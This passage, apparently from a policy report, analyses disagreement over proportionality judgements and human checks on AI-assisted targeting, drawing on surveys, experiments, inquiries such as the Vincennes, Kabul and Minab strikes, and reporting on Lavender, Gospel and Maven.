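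Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the strike only if no civilians died, allow it with almost any number of civilian deaths, name a maximum number of deaths, or say they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the rule. Those who named a number gave these answers.

| Maximum civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | Public |
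|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

If staff expected the attack on the headquarters to kill 60 civilians, between a quarter and half of the officers in the table would approve it, so two of them picked at random would disagree 38 to 50 percent of the time. Disagreement among all respondents was wider, because the table leaves out those who would accept no deaths and those who would accept almost any number. Only 99 of the 234 officers and 66 of the 289 academics gave a number for the headquarters.

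However, academics and officers on average allowed significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should, so the answers weren't arbitrary. An officer's standard may therefore be sensible and still differ enormously from another officer's.

### What narrowed the disagreement

Officers' answers differed by nationality, but combat experience made no real difference, and nor did the field in which the academics worked. For the headquarters, the middle half of American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for Israeli officers, who also tended to allow fewer deaths. The American answers may have varied more partly because people distinguish less finely between large numbers, which makes larger answers more spread out.

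Statman and his co-authors counted a group as reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of its answers was no larger than its median answer. No group met this standard. The smallest ratio of range to median was 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, and the largest was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the American officers' answers varied too much to meet almost any other.

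The Israeli figures suggest that shared training or military culture might narrow the spread of judgments, but a survey can't show why the two armies differed. Officers could also agree with each other and all be too permissive.

The scenario probably caused some of the disagreement. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who wrote a reply to the experiment, attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. Participants learned that the headquarters was valuable but that nobody could predict how its loss would affect the war. One officer could have imagined the invasion collapsing within a week and another the enemy staff moving to a spare bunker, so they would have assessed the military advantage differently. Real commanders have a target folder, so they may disagree less, but nobody seems to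 have measured by how much.

A better target folder would not remove all the disagreement. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan explains that even if the military value were known, it would have to be multiplied by a coefficient to give a permitted number of deaths, and that the experts could not supply that coefficient.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan are less pessimistic, pointing out that experts can still recognise grossly excessive harm and that the separate duty to minimise harm protects civilians even without agreement on the maximum allowed. *Unreliable protection* (2020), the academic version of the study, still expresses doubt that the proportionality rule reliably protects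 civilians, even when armies try to follow it.

### Breaking the judgement into steps

One remedy is to replace a hard question with several easier ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, tried this with 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, then answered whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it was the least harmful practical means, and whether the advantage was in proportion to the harm. They then gave an overall verdict.

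Moving the targeted car out of a built-up area raised the lawyers' approval by about 24 percentage points, and changing the goal from punishment to preventing an attack raised it by 20. Telling them that the attack to be prevented was severe made no measurable difference, although severity should greatly affect the military advantage.

Political views affected people's judgments more than any single fact did. Hawks judged the plan proportionate 91 percent of the time, centrists 78 percent and doves 52 percent. Hawks and doves adjusted their answers by similar amounts when the facts changed, so they seem to have read the evidence in much the same way from different starting points. Political views may have less effect on subjects that are less charged than counter-terrorism is in Israel.

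About 76 percent of plans passed the last question alone, but only 45 percent passed all four (or about 52 percent, based on the drop the paper reports). Much of that drop is automatic, because four questions give a plan more chances to fail than one does. The four-part test did not reduce the influence of politics or make the lawyers more responsive to the facts.

After answering all four questions, the lawyers still called the plan proportionate 80 percent of the time, which means that many approved it despite answering "no" to at least one question. A form that breaks proportionality into steps will therefore change few decisions unless a "no" at any step can stop the strike.

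### Knowing the outcome and watching the video

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can judge a commander only on what he knew at the time, as the law requires. Participants read three invented cases, one based on a 2009 air strike on stolen fuel trucks in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Everyone received the same facts about each decision, but some learned that civilians had died and others learned that none had.

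*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019), a university account of the experiment, reports that all four groups of participants showed the bias. Most people were more inclined to call an attack unlawful when it had killed civilians. Students in Israel with combat experience were the least affected, and Australian officers also did relatively well. Broude and Levy suggest that experience of making operational decisions may protect people better than legal expertise does. The experiment did not randomly assign combat experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

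An army that examines only the strikes that killed civilians will miss equally careless decisions that happened to kill none. A unit could correct for this by having reviewers read the file as it stood before the strike and write down their verdict before they learn the outcome. This would also be fairer to commanders. Levy notes that people who expect to be judged in hindsight act more cautiously, which could spare civilians but could also lead a commander to refuse justified strikes.

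Aerial video may distort legal judgement in a different way. *Above the Law* (2023) describes an attack that killed four young children and injured four others. An Israeli military investigation blamed a misreading of the drone images. That was an error of identification, but video could also affect how people weigh the harm. A commander who has counted two people in a yard may feel sure of the number and overlook the family indoors. It's unclear whether anyone has tested this. Researchers could give half of a group of officers a written description of a strike and the other half footage showing the same number of people, then compare their decisions.

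### How a number enters the decision

Adams, writing about the ethics of proportionality, describes a commander who receives the collateral damage estimate, hears the lawyer repeat a rule he already knows, and then decides while the room is silent. The commander receives the expected civilian deaths as a number but usually receives the military advantage as a description.

The American military set a cut-off for expected civilian casualties, above which a higher authority decided whether to strike. The cut-off was reportedly 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it was zero in some later operations.

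A cut-off also gives staff a reason to get the estimate below it. They might do so by attacking at night or using a smaller bomb, which would save lives. They might also change an assumption. If an estimate of 31 assumes eight people per 1,000 square feet, assuming seven would lower it to about 27 without making anyone safer. A protocol could therefore require staff to record every change they make to an assumption after the first estimate, and the evidence for it.

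AI could bring numbers into the decision earlier. A system that already ranks targets by importance could attach a casualty estimate to each one, then sort them by importance per expected death. The order of the list would then reflect a kind of proportionality judgement before anyone saw it. Public accounts of Maven do not appear to describe such a ranking, but it would be easy to build.

### The dispute over numbers

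The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey sees this as part of a longer trend. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she argues that the law requires a commander to make a reasoned judgement in the circumstances, and that armed forces have been translating parts of that judgement into thresholds and statistical models. AI systems supply such figures faster and for more strikes. She warns that commanders who come to rely on them may reason less themselves and approve unlawful attacks that an algorithm seems to justify.

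Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, is more concerned with how the options on a screen can limit the commander's agency. In the warehouse case, the screen might show three bombs and three casualty estimates but omit the option of attacking the lorries on an empty road. The commander would then miss the most important choice, even if every number shown was correct.

There is less evidence that seeing a number by itself misleads commanders. Statman and colleagues told some participants that the army expected about 30 deaths, or that 30 people had died. Academics and members of the public who saw this figure gave somewhat lower maximum acceptable death tolls, but the effect was not statistically significant in either group. There was no such effect among officers, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as the academics'. If seeing the figure does move people's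 answers towards 30, it would make them stricter about a headquarters, for which the median officer accepted 50 deaths, and more permissive about a minor target.

Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that unaided intuition has a poor record. In Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen warn that gut instinct and emotion can cut deliberation short. One officer could take "light civilian harm" to mean two deaths and another could take it to mean forty, without either noticing the difference. Written figures would let them see it, and would let others compare an estimate with the actual deaths or with what the same commander accepted a month earlier.

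Kremnitzer would also express the military advantage in lives where possible, because it is then easier to compare with the expected civilian deaths. He also proposes asking how many of our own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar advantage. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether they make commanders more consistent. An estimate of lives saved is also much less certain than a casualty estimate because it depends on what the enemy does next, and Kremnitzer himself warns that people tend to exaggerate the advantage.

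The reply is convincing for civilian harm if the estimate comes with a range and a list of what it leaves out, such as patients who would lose their only clinic. But it doesn't justify letting software divide one number by the other. Nobody has a defensible figure for how much military advantage outweighs a death, so the division would hide the choice the commander is supposed to make.

Amichai Cohen draws a different lesson from the experiment, arguing in his reply that the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the accused had also failed to take all precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. This is encouraging for protocols, because a reviewer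 can check whether someone took a precaution far more easily than judge whether 50 deaths were too many. However, a commander could follow every step and still approve a strike that kills far too many people.

### Two commanders with the same estimate

Suppose two commanders review the night strike on the warehouse. Both accept the estimate of three civilian casualties and, to be cautious, treat all three as deaths. Commander A approves the strike and Commander B refuses it. A protocol that recorded only the estimate and the decision would not show why they disagreed.

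Suppose the form also asks how many lives the strike would save and how many would have to be saved to justify each civilian death. The law does not define proportionality as a ratio, and military advantage can take forms other than lives saved, so the answers are used only to find the source of the disagreement. All the figures are invented.

| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the strike would save, in the commander's own view | 20 | 5 |
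| Lives saved needed to justify one civilian death | 2 | 5 |
| Civilian deaths the commander would accept | 10 | 1 |

In the first row, A and B disagree about facts. A thinks the munitions would supply the front for weeks, while B thinks the enemy would replace them in days. Under the protocol, that question can go to an intelligence analyst who has no stake in the strike. If the analyst's best estimate is 10 lives saved, A would accept five deaths and B would accept two. Their limits are now much closer, but A still approves the strike and B still refuses it.

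With three expected deaths, A needs the strike to save at least 6 lives and B needs at least 15. Both would have approved the strike if the analyst had estimated 20 lives saved, and refused it at 5. Between 6 and 15, they would reach different decisions even if they agreed on the facts, because the second row is a moral disagreement that no further intelligence will settle.

Reducing the harm may still make that disagreement irrelevant. If a smaller bomb or a different aim point cut the expected deaths from three to one, A would approve the strike if it saved at least 2 lives and B if it saved at least 5, so both would approve at the analyst's figure of 10. If they attacked the lorries on the empty road, they might not have to weigh any civilian deaths. A protocol should therefore require a search for less harmful options before anyone judges whether the harm is excessive.

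If no such option exists, the protocol can refer the case to a more senior commander or let one refusal block the strike. Either rule settles who decides, but not whether the decision is right. Kremnitzer suggests that mock trials could partly make up for the lack of court rulings, and an army could use the verdicts as comparison cases for its commanders. The army could also impose a single ratio on everyone. That would make decisions uniform, but if the ratio were too permissive, every commander would make the same mistake.

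## Official inquiries into mistaken attacks

No lives depended on the answers in the experiments on targeting advice, but inquiries into real attacks show how trained people checked a target, or failed to, when using live missiles. In each of the four cases below, correct information about the target existed before the attack but did not prevent it.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

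Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's testimony with the data stored in the ship's computers and found that the system had worked correctly. One operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas and assigned it to the airliner. Fogarty blamed much of the remaining error on stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the readings to fit that expectation.

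A second altitude reading 20 seconds after the first would have caught the error by showing whether the aircraft was climbing. But the large displays in front of the captain did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so he depended on what others called out.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The British board of inquiry found that the software had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's crew accepted the classification. They had about a minute to decide,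 and their training had taught them to react quickly to threats but included little on questioning the software.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq had fired only a few ballistic missiles. Almost everything the Patriot batteries tracked was friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger coalition aircraft.

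Narrower criteria might have prevented the Tornado's loss without the crew having to make a decision. An independent source of information might also have prevented it, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace.

General advice about how far to trust machines would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. An order to trust their displays could have stopped the Vincennes crew from shooting down the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew. An order to distrust them might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to trust their own expectations. Specific questions would have been more useful, such as whether the aircraft was climbing or whether anyone had a friendly aircraft on that track.

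### How an aid worker became a target in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, American drones began following a white Corolla that had stopped at a building that analysts had linked to the group. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International.

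Over about eight hours, Ahmadi gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water to take home. Military records that the *New York Times* later obtained through a lawsuit show that analysts interpreted his winding route as an attempt to avoid cameras, and people's careful handling of a package as a sign that it held explosives. When he drove into his family's courtyard, a missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

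Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. His investigators also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the missile's launch. Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time, but someone assigned specifically to look for civilians might have noticed.

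A day of surveillance could make the case against the driver seem much stronger than it was. Suppose Kabul had 5,000 white Corollas and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that analysts saw three things, each ten times as likely if the driver was a bomber than if he was not. If the three were independent, the chance that this was the right car would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 17 percent. If the third seemed suspicious only because of the first two, it would add nothing, and the chance would be about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but white Corollas were extremely common in Kabul, and analysts who already suspect a driver do not judge his next stop independently.

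Said recommended that strike cells, the teams that run such attacks, adopt procedures against confirmation bias, including a red team to challenge the assessment as it forms. He also called for better information sharing and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike.

A red team alone might not have saved Ahmadi. It could have pointed out that a laptop bag looks much like a bag of explosives from the air, and that people fill containers with water in a city where the taps fail, but it could not have known from the video alone which explanation was true. Finding out who used the office where he loaded the car would have resolved much more of the uncertainty. The best review step in this case was therefore to check an independent source, and a red team would have been useful mainly for insisting on that check. However, the strike cell believed that an attack was imminent, so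 it might have refused to wait.

### The programme that followed, and the cuts

The Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier air campaigns led the Pentagon to publish its action plan on civilian harm in August 2022. The plan placed specialists in the commands that plan and conduct strikes, and created a centre to collect lessons and advise on methods. The specialists map where civilians are, estimate who is present and suggest ways to attack that put civilians at less risk.

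Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this after he became Secretary of Defense in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the cuts reduced staff across several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take ten people about two and a half working weeks and one person about half a year. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that commanders had also decided not to involve the civilian-harm staff in planning and operations against Iran, so restoring the posts without reversing that decision would have changed little.

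### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 (the local prosecutor) to 168 (Iranian state media), and most of the dead were children. The Los Angeles Times gives the fullest account of how this happened, based on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and could share only some of what they knew.

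The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A week after the attack, Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded from the entry points in several buildings that highly accurate guided weapons had hit each one directly, which made a stray missile unlikely.

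At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but logged notes on them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

This is an awkward fact for anyone who thinks of review mainly as a matter of spotting errors. Somebody caught this one, roughly seven years early. The earlier formula for wrong approvals assumes that every error an operator catches also stops the target. A more realistic version adds the chance that a caught error reaches someone who acts on it (r):

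wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − d × r)

In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of the 50 wrong targets pass if every warning gets through, and 35 pass if only half of the warnings do. An army in that position might gain more by connecting two databases than by training its analysts to look harder. A simple rule would be to suspend a site's entry on the target list whenever an analyst raises a doubt about it, until someone resolves the doubt.

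As the war approached, the administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, including judging how each target served the operation's aims. Much of that work now took several minutes.

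The lost hours may matter less than they seem to. Staff had spent them partly on matching targets to objectives, which is a different task from checking whether a building's database entry is still correct. Losing those hours probably removed a chance for someone to open the folder and notice a playground, but it cannot explain why nobody had corrected the record during the years of peace before the war.

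Some officers apparently did raise the general problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises CNN reports that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for "expediency". If that is right, the chain failed twice, because a specific warning never got through and commanders did not act on the general one.

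### What part the software played

Albergotti wrote the first detailed account of the software's role less than three weeks after the strike, and concluded that the software was largely not to blame. Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. Central Command had built its list over decades, and AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was known and fixed. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake because it can process far more material than a human analyst, and even Iranian business listings included the school.

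Six months later, the officials from the internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Some expected the platform to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand tools like Maven in ways that differ from the contract.

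Both accounts trace the error to a human record that nobody had corrected, but they differ about why the error persisted. The later sources' version deserves more weight because they were closer to the evidence, though officials under investigation by Congress and the press also have an interest in spreading the blame. If the later sources are right, the Minab attack involved an error of omission, the kind of automation bias least studied in experiments. Palantir says it had never taken on the job of flagging outdated intelligence.

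Palantir's reply may be correct under the contract and still describe a dangerous arrangement. Staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, while the company thought the government was doing so. The analyst who had the answer had recorded it elsewhere. When the screen shows no warning, users cannot tell whether the software has checked a record and found no problem or has never checked it. The simplest remedy would be to display the date on which a person last compared the record with a current image, or to state that nobody has.

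Since the strike, Palantir has built a tool into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tool has already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could have prevented the disaster, although nobody has said how many bad records the tool misses or how many valid targets it wrongly questions.

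Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list have outdated records, and the tool flags 80 percent of those. If staff rely on the tool alone, 4 get through. If they also check independently and catch 60 percent of what the tool misses, one or two get through. With the same checks and no tool, 8 get through. In the worst case, which the officials describe at Minab, staff leave the checking to software that doesn't do it, and all 20 get through. The tool is probably an improvement, even if it makes staff check less. But it can't find a school that appears in none of the sources it searches, so staff need to know which sources those are.

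### Which check would have caught it

Several steps in the warehouse example could have stopped the Minab strike. The published accounts show roughly what happened to each.

| Step | What it could have shown | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Check the age of each input | The classification was older than the walls | Commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence |
| Seek an independent source | Public listings named a school | Analysts missed them or did not add them to the database |
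| Check civilian presence | Painted walls, a pitch and, on a school day, children | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site |
| Take legal advice | A school may not be attacked unless it has become a military objective | The record available for review still described a military site |
| Check again before release | Old and new images would have differed | It is unclear whether anyone compared them |

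Comparing images looks like the strongest of these checks, because it needed no spy inside the base and no guess about Iranian intentions, and the difference had been visible for years. The warehouse operator was short of recent images, whereas at Minab they existed but nobody with power over the target list compared them with the old record. A rule about the maximum age of an image would therefore not have been enough unless it also covered the age of the judgement based on that image.

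The Los Angeles Times is cautious about whether a civilian-harm review would have flagged the school. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. The specialists map the civilian surroundings of targets, and the school operated openly, so they would probably have found it if they had spent even an hour on the site. But they might not have reached the site on a list of more than 1,000 targets.

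Legal review and collateral damage estimation were much weaker safeguards here. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base has no legal reason to object to the strike. As in the warehouse case, a casualty estimate based on the wrong label would have left out the people inside, so staff would have seen no reason to wait until night, when the classrooms would have been empty.

### The UN mission's finding

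In September 2026 the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that, in carrying out the strike, the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and rejected the idea that the damage had spilled over from an attack on the base.

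The physical evidence for this is good. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) describes seven detonation points across the school and the base. YAC News is a campaigning outlet, but the article quotes the UN report at length. The first missile hit the school's lower floor. The second hit the upper floor shortly afterwards, when children had moved there.

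The mission also concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to the report, as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

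Much depends on that last step. A failure to take feasible precautions breaches the law of armed conflict, and Amnesty International argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence would be such a breach. A war crime normally also requires a guilty state of mind. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally demands intent and knowledge. (Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of that court.)

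The evidence about awareness is mixed. Nothing suggests that the people who approved the strike ever saw the analyst's 2019 note, which counts against awareness. The reported warnings about old intelligence count in favour, since a commander who hears that the records are unreliable and orders the strikes anyway has accepted a risk, even without knowing which record is wrong. If the CNN reports are accurate, the decision to go ahead without rechecking the list was plausibly reckless. That description fits the staff who handled this one target less well.

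The mission had to infer all this from outside. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that the findings captured only part of what had happened (transcript in UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The mission's 73 interviews were for the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's killing of protesters. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House and the State Department dismissed the findings without offering a different account of the strike.

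The Straits Times reports that, according to the UN mission's report, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. This seems to conflict with the explanation based on the outdated record, but both could be true if planners believed that the commander was on the base and the database counted the school as one of its buildings. The two kinds of information need different checks, because a building's function may stay the same for years while a report of a person's location can be out of date within hours. Watching the site that morning would have tested both and would probably have shown children arriving, but it is unclear whether anyone did so.

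### The Pentagon's unpublished report

Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault for the school strike, and that a formal investigation would interview everyone from planners to launch crews. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson had said the day before that the Pentagon would release a full report.

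A general from outside Central Command led the investigation. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise-missile base, and that the investigation was nearly finished, according to Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The UN mission found no sign of military use of the school itself, and even if the school was on an active base, that alone would not make it a lawful target.

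By September, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike. The Navy's findings on the Vincennes came out, with deletions, less than seven weeks after the ship shot down the airliner. The military admitted within three weeks that the Kabul strike was a mistake, and the inspector general presented his conclusions about six weeks after that.

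The delay also means that units with the same fault in their own target lists cannot use the report to correct it. The Jerusalem Post, summarising CNN, reports that Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews from the investigation, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual wider intelligence review, in which analysts, generally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine everything known about a strike. One source said that the review could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the same kind of review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

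### Why failures alone are a poor guide

Every inquiry in this section began after people had been killed. Investigators worked backwards from the deaths and found checks that someone had skipped. Each skipped check looks decisive once the outcome is known, but investigators seldom ask how often people skipped the same checks and no harm followed.

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets, 200 of which specialists had reviewed. One of the reviewed targets and four of the unreviewed ones turn out to be wrong. An inquiry into those five strikes would report that four had received no review, but the error rate is 0.5 percent in both groups, so the figures give no sign that review helped. Minab is an even weaker test of civilian-harm review, because commanders had kept the specialists out of planning. If hardly any of the first day's targets had such a review, its absence cannot explain why this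 target was wrong and others were right.

Inquiries also don't capture the checks that work. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, someone would have taken the school off the list, and no journalist or investigator would have heard of it. There may be hundreds of such corrections, or very few. Not all failures get an inquiry, either. A destroyed school draws worldwide attention, but when one wrongly identified man is killed in a car at night, there may be nobody with the standing to ask about it.

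The Pentagon could learn more from checking a sample of its own target list than from another study of one strike. It could randomly select 200 targets it had approved by 28 February and have analysts use the satellite images that existed on that date to judge what each site was, without seeing the database entry or the result of any attack. If four records proved to be outdated, the share of outdated records on the whole list would probably be between 0.5 and 5 percent, or about 5 to 50 records with a fault like the one at Minab on a list of 1,000 targets.

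## Civilian harm in campaigns that used AI targeting

Counts of strikes and deaths cover whole campaigns, including the many attacks that no inquiry examines, but a death toll combines deaths that have different causes. Operators may approve the wrong target, commanders may knowingly accept civilian deaths around the right one, and an army may strike more often. Checking a target's identity more carefully prevents only the deaths caused by wrong targets.

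### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two AI systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb, and Lavender proposes people to target. According to The Conversation's account of his reporting, the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Abraham's sources on Lavender were six Israeli intelligence officers who, Common Dreams reports, had used AI to generate targets during the war.

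Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army relied almost completely on the Lavender system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to check why it had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man came home, often to his family. The army preferred unguided bombs against junior militants, according to a CNN report summarized in Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*.

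The figure of 20 seconds per name has a narrower basis than most retellings suggest. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer describes normally spending about 20 seconds on a target, enough to check that it was male. This is one person's account, not a measured average, but it is plausible if nobody had to check more than the target's sex.

Abraham wrote that the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found an error rate of about 10 percent. This figure therefore measures how often the recommendations were wrong before review and doesn't show how many errors the officers caught. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Nobody appears to have published how many of those people the army attacked. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant, since Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed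 group.

The number of names did not rule out a longer check. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working 12-hour shifts could finish in about 15 days. Whether a longer check was possible depended mainly on staffing and how soon commanders wanted to strike.

The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*, but it denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it said the output was only advisory and people made the key decisions. It also said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes and denied causing excessive civilian casualties. Much of this is compatible with Abraham's account, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds still formally makes the decision. Records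 of how long officers spent on each name would settle whether reviews were that short, but the military does not appear to have released any.

### Accepted deaths and hurried approvals

In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and they could rarely risk ten or more. The order also allowed strikes on thousands of low-ranking fighters who had not been a priority before. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

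Limits like these could explain more of the deaths than hurried approval does. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people on a list, including 100 civilians whom the software has wrongly marked as fighters, and each strike kills an average of five other civilians nearby.

| | Strikes | Wrongly marked people killed | Other civilians killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective review | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
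| Review removes half of the wrong names | 950 | 50 | 4,750 | 4,800 |
| Review removes every wrong name | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| No effective review, but a stricter limit cuts nearby deaths to one per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

With these invented numbers, perfect review of the names would prevent 12 percent of the deaths, and the stricter limit would prevent 78 percent. The limit would also prevent more deaths in other cases where strikes on correctly identified fighters kill several bystanders each. If the rules allowed almost no bystander deaths, wrong names would cause nearly all of the harm, and checking them would prevent a much larger share of it.

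The example somewhat understates what review can do, because it treats review as only an identity check. With half an hour, an officer might also discover that three families live in the building. But this would save them only if the limit is low enough to stop the strike, or if somebody then looks for another time or place to attack. An officer with a limit of 20 also has less reason to count carefully.

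Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. This is a correlation across very different wars, but many of the operations took place before the US military had any AI targeting software, so that software can't fully explain the toll.

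### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military brought Maven's computer vision to Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compared the two years on either side of that date. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from them.

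| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

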